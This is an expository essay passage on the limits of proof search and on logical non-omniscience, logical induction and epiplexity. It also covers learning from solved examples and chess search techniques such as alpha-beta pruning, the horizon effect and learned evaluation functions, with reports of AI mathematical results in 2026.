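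Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols is a problem in NP, because a proposed proof can be checked in polynomial time. Aaronson explains that the problem is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP. Such a method exists if and only if P = NP. Even then, it might be too slow to fulfil Gödel's hope. A method that took *n*<sup>100</sup> steps would be polynomial, but it would need 10<sup>300</sup> steps to look for a proof of 1,000 symbols.

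Nearly all complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different, and hence that no polynomial-time method exists for finding short proofs, but nobody has proved it. Generalised chess is known to have no polynomial-time method, because it is EXPTIME-complete. The search for short proofs is also in EXPTIME, but nobody has shown that it is as hard as everything else in the class. Aaronson lists the kind of argument used for program D among the techniques that theorists have proved too weak by themselves to separate P from NP.

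P versus NP was still open at the beginning of December 2026, although AI systems had settled several related questions in the preceding months. One concerned 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The exponential time hypothesis stated that any method for solving 3-SAT needs at least *c*<sup>*n*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* greater than 1. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October that one of their models had disproved the hypothesis. OpenAI's proof also passed a mechanical check in Lean, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The new method is faster than every exponential of this kind, but it is not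 polynomial, so P and NP may still differ. In November the two companies' models proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which also leaves the original question unresolved, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

Hundreds of studies had relied on the exponential time hypothesis, though Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, had publicly doubted it for years. Its failure is a reason to be careful with other conjectures about hardness, although P ≠ NP was always safer because it rules out only polynomial-time methods.

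### Two limits that need no conjecture

Theorists have proved some lower bounds outright. One concerns Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Its sentences include "every number is either *y* + *y* or *y* + *y* + 1 for some *y*", which means every number is even or odd. Mojżesz Presburger showed around 1930 that a procedure can determine whether any given sentence in the theory is true, so Church and Turing's result does not apply to it.

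*Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (Fischer and Rabin, 1974) proves that, for some sentences of any sufficiently large length *n*, every such procedure needs more than 2<sup>2<sup>*cn*</sup></sup> steps, where *c* is a positive constant. If *c* were one-tenth, some sentence of 100 symbols would take more than 10<sup>308</sup> steps, and every ten additional symbols would square that number. The proof works because short sentences about addition can describe multiplication up to an enormous limit, and can therefore describe enormously long computations.

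*Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (1998), a reprint of the paper, gives the same bound on the length of the shortest proofs for any complete set of axioms that is easy to recognise. This obstacle differs from P versus NP, where the problem is finding a short proof and a lucky guess would solve it. Guessing doesn't help when even the shortest proof is too long to write down.

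The other bound concerns resolution, a rule that many automatic theorem provers use. From "*A* or *p*" and "*B* or not *p*", it derives "*A* or *B*". To prove a statement, a program assumes it is false and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose two pigeons are both in a hole that holds only one. The assumptions are *a* (the first pigeon is in the hole), *b* (the second is) and "not *a* or not *b*". Applying the rule to *a* and the last assumption gives "not *b*", which contradicts *b*.

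If *n* + 1 pigeons are placed in *n* holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of resolution proofs of this pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with *n*. A search program restricted to resolution will therefore fail to prove this obvious fact when *n* is large, even if it chooses every step perfectly.

Haken also pointed out that polynomial-length proofs exist in extended resolution, which allows a program to define new variables. These proofs remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. If a pigeon occupies the last hole, it moves to wherever the last pigeon was, and the last pigeon leaves along with the last hole. New variables describe the resulting arrangement, which has one pigeon and one hole fewer. Repeating this leads to two pigeons and one hole. The exponential length thus comes from the restriction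 to resolution, and suitable new variables avoid it. Theorists don't know whether some richer system gives short proofs of every truth of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but most believe that none does.

Raz (2003), in *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds*, describes exponential lower bounds on the length of resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle, which hold however many more pigeons than holes there are. Certain ways of writing P ≠ NP in propositional logic therefore have no short resolution proofs either.

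### Hard in the worst case

These theorems all concern the worst case. Fischer and Rabin's bound applies to some sentences of each length, and the sentences in their proof describe long computations that nobody would otherwise write down. Proof assistants routinely settle everyday statements about addition in a moment. There may be no polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, but programs called SAT solvers often solve very large problems of this type. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used one to show that if every number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>2</sup>. The formula had 3,745 variables, and so about 10<sup>1127</sup> possible assignments, but the computation took only around four years of processor time, spread over 800 cores.

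Proofs are also easier to find than in the toy count because mathematicians arrange them around intermediate statements. If someone searching for the 20-step proof already knows which statement holds after ten steps, they need only two searches through 50<sup>10</sup> candidates each, or about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> in all. The machine that needed 300 million years would finish in a fifth of a second. Finding the right intermediate statement may be hard, but a search is much more likely to succeed for a theorem whose proof breaks up into lemmas that are useful elsewhere than for an arbitrary string of symbols that happens to be a theorem.

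Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argued that despite such considerations, AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions. Their argument has three premises. First, finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding provability accurately measures how difficult that is. Second, this complexity is high for a wide range of logics and axioms. Third, when a problem's complexity is this high, no computer that people can build will be able to decide arbitrary instances of it.

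Dean and Naibo acknowledged that the questions people ask might be easier or harder than the general problem, and examined three computer successes. These were Heule's result, a 1996 proof in algebra for which a program generated 49,548 equations in eight days, and a large set of points without a certain pattern, found after about 2.5 million rounds of suggestions from a language model. In each case, they argued, a machine had generated candidates and tested them until one worked. The method suited these problems because each could be solved by finding some finite object. The Riemann hypothesis, however, is equivalent to a statement that *every* whole number has a certain property, which can't be proved by testing individual numbers. They knew of no high-profile open question that a computer had resolved, and thought that such a result might still be a long way off.

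In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Dean and Naibo had listed both problems as examples of substantial open questions. Between the two results, OpenAI released more than 700 papers on hundreds of other problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

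The theorems behind the argument still hold, since none of them concerns any particular open question. The events of 2026 undermine the first premise. The complexity of deciding provability in general turned out to be a poor guide to whether a machine could settle the questions on mathematicians' lists, and so did the form of a statement. Testing numbers cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a proof is a finite object, and a machine can search for one. Dean and Naibo had seen this possibility but expected the search to be too difficult in practice.

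Still, hundreds of solved problems are a small and biased sample. Nobody knows how many others the same models attempted without success, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether a proof exists. OpenAI also tried its model on the other open Millennium Prize Problems, including P versus NP, which is still unsolved. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project that set AI agents to work on P versus NP in November. In the first twenty hours, the agents produced hundreds of small results that Lean accepted, but Maier saw no sign that they were any closer to an answer.

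Dean and Naibo ended by asking why the machines they had studied succeeded after examining only a tiny fraction of the candidates. It was unclear whether something about the problems explained this or whether it was luck. After hundreds of solved problems, luck is hard to believe. If each line of the Riemann proof were a choice among 50 steps, the number of candidates of that length would have about 29 million digits. The search must have depended on regularities in mathematics that this count leaves out.

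## Why known rules still leave something to learn

Regularities like these already follow from the rules. A player of the counter game who notices that every multiple of three is a losing position has received no new information about the game. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, with no information about the game beyond its rules. If the player and the program had complete information from the start, it is hard to say what they learned.

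Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it knows everything that follows from what it knows. According to Aaronson, most formal accounts of knowledge treat agents this way. They let an agent apply rules such as "whoever knows P and knows Q also knows P-and-Q" any number of times. No real person is like this. For example, people can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used the term "problem of logical omniscience" for the task of finding an account in which people can learn something new just by thinking.

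Some researchers have found it useful to define knowledge in a way that makes programs logically omniscient. In *Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Dietterich preferred to say that a program knows any fact it has been told or could infer from its other knowledge, however much time and memory the inference took. Learning is then any increase in knowledge. A program can learn by being told something, or by making an inductive leap to a belief that its knowledge doesn't entail. For example, a program that knows that three jacks beat two queens and three tens beat two eights might conclude that three of a kind always beats a pair. Finding a faster way to infer something doesn't count as learning. Dietterich acknowledged that, unfortunately, this definition implies that a program that knows the rules of chess also knows the optimal strategy.

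The survey also describes Fagin and Halpern's alternative, which distinguishes implicit beliefs from explicit ones. A programmer might count a belief as explicit if the program has stored it or can compute it within a fixed time. On this definition, a chess program learns when it improves, but so does any program that someone runs through a better compiler, the software that translates it into machine instructions. The definition therefore includes what AlphaZero did, which the earlier one excludes, but puts it in the same category as routine engineering.

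### Knowing a fast method

Most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 = 1591, perhaps by computing 40<sup>2</sup> − 3<sup>2</sup>. They would take much longer to find the prime factors of 1591, although both answers express the same fact. Aaronson, who takes this example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, concludes that only a small part of knowledge concerns individual statements, and that much of it consists of methods for answering a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Someone can know a fast method for multiplying without knowing one for factoring.

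This proposal need not bring omniscience back. An agent that can compute *f* and *g* efficiently can also compute *f*(*g*(*x*)) efficiently, but Alan Cobham showed in 1965 that repeating such steps without limit need not let the agent compute everything. Cobham's axioms start from addition, multiplication and a few other simple functions, and allow combining them or repeating one a limited number of times, provided that the results don't grow too long. They generate exactly the functions that a machine can compute in polynomial time. They don't generate exponentiation, because writing down *x*<sup>*y*</sup> can take exponentially many digits. An agent can therefore know everything that follows from Cobham's axioms and still be unable to play perfect chess on boards of every size.

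One of the three objections Aaronson raises to this account is that an agent who already knows every polynomial-time method can never learn a new one. He replies that people can have an ability without knowing they have it, perhaps because they don't realise what a certain method computes. He concedes that this reply requires a further explanation of how people know about methods. Even so, the account already explains some ignorance. For example, people may be unable to factor large numbers because no fast method exists.

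Another objection is that the same question belongs to many families. Deciding whether a large number is composite is hard for people in general, but easy if the number ends in 0. Whether someone knows that 432,150 is composite depends on whether they notice its last digit. So an account of what a person knows has to include which family they recognise the question as part of.

The objection most relevant to chess is that the ordinary board has a fixed size, so perfect play takes constant time, and by Cobham's axioms anyone who knows the rules also knows how to play perfectly. Aaronson answers that growth rates have usually been a good guide in practice, and that it is reasonable to rely on them until they fail in a particular case. Ellman defines intractability relative to a limit on time and memory. This definition applies directly to the ordinary board, but it provides no axioms for what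 an agent knows. Aaronson himself thinks complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case where questions grow without bound.

### Odds on facts that are already settled

People also have opinions about answers they can't yet work out. Strong chess players, for example, think the opening position is probably a draw. This is logical uncertainty, uncertainty about something that already follows from what one knows, and standard probability theory doesn't allow it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give the example of the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the statement is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because arithmetic allows no other result. The laws of probability require that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as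 A. So if the digit is a 7, a reasoner who obeys these laws must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, the probability that White can force a win must be either 0 or 1.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had chess in mind, called a probability "dynamic" if thinking alone can change it. A player might give White a 60 per cent chance of winning, look two moves further, see that White will lose the queen, and lower the estimate to 5 per cent. The player has observed nothing new about the position. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the laws of probability so that a person has to respect an implication only after establishing it. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, his proposal doesn't settle what probabilities to assign before then. Someone could be 99 per cent sure that a digit they hadn't yet computed was a 7, and stay that sure until they computed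 it.

Garrabrant and colleagues' answer, logical induction, starts from an old argument about betting. A reasoner's probabilities are open to a Dutch book if a bookmaker can offer bets that look fair by those probabilities but are certain to lose the reasoner money overall. In the classic version of the argument, the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Logical induction limits the bookmaker's computation as well as the reasoner's.

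On each day *n*, the reasoner sets a price P<sub>*n*</sub>(φ) between 0 and 1 dollar for every statement φ. A share in φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50 per cent. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to each day's prices. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with the statements proved so far. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if its strategy for day *n* can be computed in time polynomial in *n*.

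Suppose a tenth of the digits of π are sevens and no fast method predicts which ones. If the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share in each statement. It would receive 20 cents every time and pay out a dollar one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion must therefore set prices that approach 10 cents for later digits. More generally, if an efficient method can find a pattern among mathematical truths, the prices must eventually reflect it, and this can happen long before the theorem prover reaches the statements involved.

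The criterion also implies that the price of each statement converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when the price was low and selling when it was high. The limiting prices must obey the laws of probability, and a statement that the theory can neither prove nor refute must have a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

*Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account of the same work, describes an algorithm that meets the criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader makes no trades. The algorithm is far too slow to use. To track what the traders could gain or lose, it has to consider every assignment of true and false that the proofs so far allow, and a hundred undecided statements can have 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>)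 such assignments. It also has to search for suitable prices every day.

Even with a faster algorithm, the guarantees would apply only in the long run. Someone could replace the first billion days of prices with arbitrary numbers without violating the criterion, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a finite number of days. For a single question, such as whether White has a forced win, the criterion ensures that the price eventually approaches the right answer, but it does not constrain the price on any earlier day. It therefore shows that reasonable probabilities for settled facts are possible, but it does not determine what odds a chess player should give today.

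### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

A trained network seems to contain a great deal of information about chess, but it is not obvious where that information comes from. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note that the rules fit in a few hundred bytes and that the training program is also short. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, has tens of millions of parameters.

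Self-play adds almost no information by either of the two standard measures. Claude Shannon's measure, entropy, is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process, H(*X*) = E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/P(*X*)], where E is the average. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. The output of a deterministic calculation never has more entropy than the input. Andrei Kolmogorov's measure, the complexity K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. For any program *f*, K(*f*(*x*)) is at most K(*x*) + K(*f*) plus a constant. Anyone with the rules, the training program and the starting values for its random choices could regenerate AlphaZero's network exactly, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is small.

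Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to the assumption, shared by both measures, that the observer has unlimited computation. Such an observer doesn't need the network, because it can rerun the training or search the whole game tree. For an observer with limited computation, a short description of the training is very different from the result of thousands of hours of it.

They therefore define information relative to a time limit, *T*. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to the possible data and finish within *T* steps. Let *P*\* be the one that minimises

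|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. The two parts of this minimum are the epiplexity S<sub>*T*</sub> and the time-bounded entropy H<sub>*T*</sub>:

S<sub>*T*</sub>(*X*) = |*P*\*| and H<sub>*T*</sub>(*X*) = E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*\*(*X*)].

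Epiplexity is the amount of structure the observer can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable. A million coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have almost none of either.

A pseudorandom generator creates time-bounded entropy by calculation. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output's time-bounded entropy for a polynomial-time observer is nearly as large as the whole string, while its epiplexity is negligible. The result assumes that such generators exist, which would imply P ≠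 NP and so remains unproved.

Their theorem about structure is much weaker. Under a similar assumption, they proved that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, so this bound is far too small to explain a network that takes up megabytes. The evidence for large amounts of learnable structure comes from experiments.

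No one can search through all possible programs, so the experiments use neural networks instead and estimate how much each network absorbs during training. The loss is the number of bits needed to record each new piece of data using the network, and the simplest estimate adds up how far the loss at each step exceeds its final value. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits to 1 over a million pieces of data, the estimate is a million bits. If it never falls, or falls almost at once, the estimate is close to zero. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data that the first one generates and counts the bits needed to transmit those data. It usually gives an estimate several times smaller, but takes two to ten times as long to run.

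### Short rules with long consequences

Elementary cellular automata make good test cases because their rules are even shorter than those of chess. A row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes in steps, and each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps and measured the information in data sets of 100 million cells.

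Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out and the pattern has simply moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, time-bounded entropy was as high as it could be, and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly throughout training, and the data had both substantial entropy and high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short and take equally little computation to run, so what an observer can learn from the results depends on something other than a rule's length or the computation it needs.

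The same rule can also require a long or a short description, depending on how much computation the observer has. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out an intermediate row every four steps. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they received more computation. Past a threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned the short exact rule and applied it repeatedly, whereas the direct networks had to learn a growing collection of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. No machine has enough computation to cross the corresponding threshold in chess.

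A predictor may need methods that played no part in producing the data. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, then hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. They needed only the rule and a deletion to generate the data, but predicting it well requires working out which starting rows are consistent with the cells seen so far. The networks reached the best possible predictions, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the measured epiplexity also increased.

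### The same chess games in two orders

In Shannon's theory, the total information in two facts doesn't depend on the order in which someone learns them: H(*X*) + H(*Y* given *X*) = H(*Y*) + H(*X* given *Y*). For an observer with limited computation, the order can matter a great deal. Anyone who has seen two prime numbers can predict their product, but someone who sees the product first may be unable to predict the primes. Finzi and colleagues proved that this asymmetry exists if there are suitable one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

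The researchers looked for a similar effect in human chess games from Lichess. One version of the data gave the moves of each game followed by the final position, and the other gave the final position first. With the moves first, a network can find the final position by playing through them. With the position first, it has to predict moves that lead there. They trained networks with between 1 million and 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters of text. The position-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, but the difference vanished when the networks had little computation.

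The researchers then gave a 10-million-parameter network from each group 50,000 further examples of two new tasks. The networks were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles. The position-first network was significantly more accurate at judging positions, a task with nine possible answers ranging from a large advantage for Black to a large advantage for White. It had predicted the original data less well, but had apparently learned more about chess positions from them.

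Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because it measures how much structure a network acquires, whatever that structure is about. The experiment illustrates this, since only one of the two tasks benefited. The estimates also depend on the type of network and how well the researchers trained it, and another program might describe the same data more briefly.

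Finzi and colleagues argue by analogy with the automata that AlphaZero's computation created the information in its network, but they did not measure the epiplexity of its own games. The number of parameters doesn't show how much information the network contains, because storing the parameters directly can take far more bits than describing what the network learned. The definitions remove the contradiction between a short training program and an informative network, but they don't show how much AlphaZero knows about chess or what it knows.

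### What solved examples add

AlphaZero had to generate its own examples, but many learners start with problems someone else has solved. Tadepalli and Natarajan (1996), in *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*, asked why solved problems help a learner that already has the full rules. A standard table of integrals, for example, contains everything calculus students need to solve any solvable exercise, but they still have to study worked examples before they can solve new exercises quickly.

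In their framework, the learner receives a test for recognising solved problems, a set of permitted steps, and random problems with a teacher's solutions. It must produce a solver that runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, gives the teacher's solution to nearly every new problem from the same source. A speedup from exponential to polynomial time counts as learning, but one from a better compiler or a faster computer doesn't. This distinction between learning and routine engineering avoids the difficulty with explicit beliefs.

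The number of examples needed depends on how many solvers the learner is considering. Suppose there are *N* candidates, all fast, and at least one always agrees with the teacher. A candidate that disagrees on more than a fraction ε of problems has a probability of at most (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> of matching the teacher on *m* random examples. The probability that any such candidate survives is therefore at most *N*(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

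*m* = (1/ε)(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)).

Because *m* depends only on the logarithm of *N*, a manageable number of examples can select a good solver from an astronomical number of candidates. The learner also needs an efficient way to find a candidate that fits the examples.

Tadepalli and Natarajan tested the theory on the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 frame with one empty space. It has 181,440 solvable positions. A solver can put the empty space in its place, then tile 1, then tile 2 and so on, using a stored sequence of moves for each place where the next tile might be. A sequence may disturb the tiles already in place, but it always restores them. Its effect on those tiles and the next one doesn't depend on how the remaining tiles are arranged, so the solver needs only 35 sequences. According to the formula, 266 examples are enough for 90 per cent accuracy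 with 90 per cent confidence. In practice, the program solved 98.7 per cent of new problems after 40 examples.

The rules made each example more useful, because the learner could apply a solution one step at a time, recover every intermediate position and see which sequence had dealt with each tile. A program for symbolic integration learned in the same way. From solutions to the integrals of sin *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup> and cos *x* + sin *x*, it could learn when to split a sum into separate integrals, and the later steps could teach it other rules. It matched the teacher on 99 per cent of test problems within 30 examples, although these all came from a narrow family. A learner that knows the rules and the goal can therefore learn several things from one solution, which helps to explain Ellman's observation that someone learning the card game hearts should learn faster from watching an expert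 if they know the aim of the game.

According to Tadepalli and Natarajan, examples show the learner which kinds of problem come up in practice and spare it a computationally demanding search for solutions. They state that constructing a fast solver without examples can be intractable, but they prove only that examples are sufficient under certain conditions.

One of those conditions is that a fast solver exists among the candidates. The Eight Puzzle meets it because the 35 sequences exploit the structure of its positions. Those sequences don't give the shortest solutions, and finding the shortest solutions on larger versions of the puzzle is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This learner would probably fail if its teacher always gave the shortest solution, since no single table of sequences would reproduce all the answers. No polynomial-time solver exists for perfect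 play in chess on boards of every size, so the theorem cannot apply there, however many solved positions the learner sees. Even so, a fast program might find the best move in most of the positions that players reach.

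## Cutting search short and filling in with an estimate

A chess program that can't search to the end of the game tries each of its own moves, each reply and perhaps several more half-moves, then applies an evaluation function to every position where it stops. It then works backwards as in the counter game, using the estimates in place of final results. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, calls this combination the search-eval architecture, which dates from the earliest days of computer chess.

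Searching and estimating make up for each other's weaknesses. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives the example of a position with equal material in which White has slightly more space. An estimate of that position alone gives White a small advantage. But White can sacrifice a bishop for the pawn on h7 with check, and when Black's king takes the bishop, a knight gives another check. In every continuation, White then either checkmates or wins material, and those later positions are much easier to judge. A search that stopped as soon as Black took the bishop would favor Black, because by then White has given up a bishop, worth three points, for a pawn, worth one.

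### Shannon's formula

Shannon proposed the following evaluation function as an illustration:

*f* = 200Δ*K* + 9Δ*Q* + 5Δ*R* + 3(Δ*B* + Δ*N*) + Δ*P* − 0.5(Δ*D* + Δ*S* + Δ*I*) + 0.1Δ*M*

Each Δ means White's number minus Black's, so Δ*Q* is 1 if White has one more queen than Black. *K*, *Q*, *R*, *B*, *N* and *P* are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *D*, *S* and *I* are the numbers of three kinds of weak pawn: doubled pawns (two on the same column), backward pawns (left behind by their neighbours) and isolated pawns (with no friendly pawn on either neighbouring column). *M* is the number of legal moves a player has. The king gets 200 points so that losing it outweighs everything else.

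Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on c6 and pawns on a7, b7, f7, g7 and h7. The kings cancel out, and the rest of the formula gives White a lead of 0.7, a little less than the value of a pawn.

| Term | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 5 = 8 | +1.0 |
| Weak pawns | 1 (on a2) | 0 | −0.5 |
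| Legal moves | 22 | 20 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | +0.7 |

These weights are guesses about what tends to win. The rules of chess define how a rook moves, but they don't make it worth five pawns. Shannon called 0.5 and 0.1 a rough estimate, and said the principles behind the formula were generalisations from many games, with only statistical validity. Counterexamples are easy to find. If White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, White has 30 possible moves to Black's 20, so the formula gives White a lead of 1.0, the same as for winning a pawn. Moving that pawn only one square gets the same score, though strong players do it far less often.

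The minimax value of a position can only be a win, a draw or a loss, but these estimates vary almost continuously. Shannon thought this was appropriate for players who make mistakes, since winning is easy for a player who is a queen ahead but may be very difficult for one who is only a pawn ahead. Two players with unlimited intellects would not need such distinctions, because they would look at the opening position and either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

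### Pruning without losing accuracy

Shannon illustrated the search with a position in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. White wants a high score and Black a low one, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest score among Black's replies. In his example those lowest scores were +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the first move. The table shows one set of estimates that gives those results.

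| White's move | Estimates after Black's replies, in order | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, 0 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, −1 | −6 |

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move without looking at all nine positions:

1. The program evaluates all three replies to A. The lowest score is +1, so White can be sure of at least +1 by playing A.
2. The first reply to B scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less, and B cannot be better than A. The program skips the other two replies.
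3. The first reply to C scores +3, so C might still be better than A. The second scores −6, which rules C out, and the program skips the third.

The program has evaluated six positions instead of nine. If it had considered the moves in the order B, C, A, it would have needed to evaluate all nine, because neither −7 nor −6 is good enough to rule out anything that follows. In deeper searches, the program tracks two numbers. Alpha is the highest score White can already force, and beta is the lowest score to which Black can already hold White. The program abandons a position once it is clear that one of the players would avoid it.

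The savings grow quickly with depth. With 35 moves in each position, a full search ten half-moves deep reaches 35<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup>, final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta pruning reduces this to 2 × 35<sup>5</sup> − 1, or about 105 million. At a million positions per second, the full search would take 87 years and the pruned one 105 seconds. Real programs can't order the moves perfectly, but simple guesses, such as trying captures first or starting with the move that looked best in a shallower search, help a great deal.

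Alpha-beta pruning always gives the same score as a full search to the same depth with the same evaluation function, so any error in that score comes from the estimates at the cut-off.

Shannon also considered saving time by having the program ignore moves that look pointless. He calculated that examining every line three moves deep for each side would take about 10<sup>9</sup> evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one evaluation per microsecond. A chess master whom de Groot asked to think aloud considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon therefore suggested a second function that would score how much each move deserved exploring, with high scores for checks and captures. He warned that this function must not discard moves that merely look bad, since a move that leaves a piece open to capture is often very strong. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this method can miss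 the best move.

### The horizon effect

An estimate is most misleading when the search stops in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen takes Black's queen and the search ends there, White appears to be nine points ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon concluded that a program should apply its evaluation function only in quiet positions. As a crude test, he suggested searching further if the opponent is giving check, if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, or if a piece has more attackers than defenders. The program would always look at least two moves ahead, and never more than about ten. Programmers now call this kind of extension quiescence search.

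In 1973 the computer scientist Hans Berliner gave the name "horizon effect" to mistakes that programs make because an important event lies just beyond the depth of their search. Suppose a program searches four half-moves ahead and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop on the fourth. It then finds that it can first give up a pawn, creating a threat that the opponent must deal with. This delays the loss of the bishop to the sixth half-move, beyond the reach of the search. The program compares losing a bishop, worth three points, with losing a pawn, worth one, and gives up the pawn. The bishop is still trapped, and the program ends up four points behind. Quiescence search, which continues past the depth limit until the position is stable, may not help if it follows only captures and checks, because the opponent's plan to win the bishop may begin with a move that is neither.

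In other positions, no realistic search depth is enough. Klein describes an online game from 2008 between the program Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Rybka had more material, but the pawns had locked together in a way that favoured Nakamura. Rybka's evaluation function put it ahead, so it avoided a draw by repetition, and it eventually made a bad move and lost. Searching slightly deeper would not have helped, because the estimate stayed wrong for as far ahead as the program could look.

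### Learning the weights

A program can get better estimates by using the results of games to set the weights. Shannon had considered a program that would adjust its own formula in this way, but thought the methods proposed until then were impractical. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) describes how Arthur Samuel did it for checkers in 1959. Samuel chose the features himself, and his program learned their weights from games against people and against itself. It reached a presentable amateur level. Samuel wrote that he wanted a better way to learn the weights and a way for the program to discover new features.

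For decades, most chess programmers kept writing evaluation functions by hand. Deep Blue's had 8,000 terms. According to Epstein, its developers tuned the weights by hand on positions from thousands of expert games, with help from a team of grandmasters. The program usually searched six to eight moves ahead and occasionally up to twenty.

This approach requires experts who can explain what they know. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder. He asked a strong player what was wrong with some of Shredder's moves, hoping to correct the formula, and the player replied, "Nah, you just don't play like that". A neural network can learn from examples of good and bad positions without anyone having to explain the difference.

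Neural networks were too slow for programs that examine millions of positions per second until 2018, when Yu Nasu designed the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A simplified version for chess has 768 inputs, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. An input is 1 if that piece is on that square and 0 otherwise. The first layer might consist of 1,000 sums, each of which adds up the weights of all the pieces on the board. With 30 pieces, computing these sums from scratch takes 30,000 additions.

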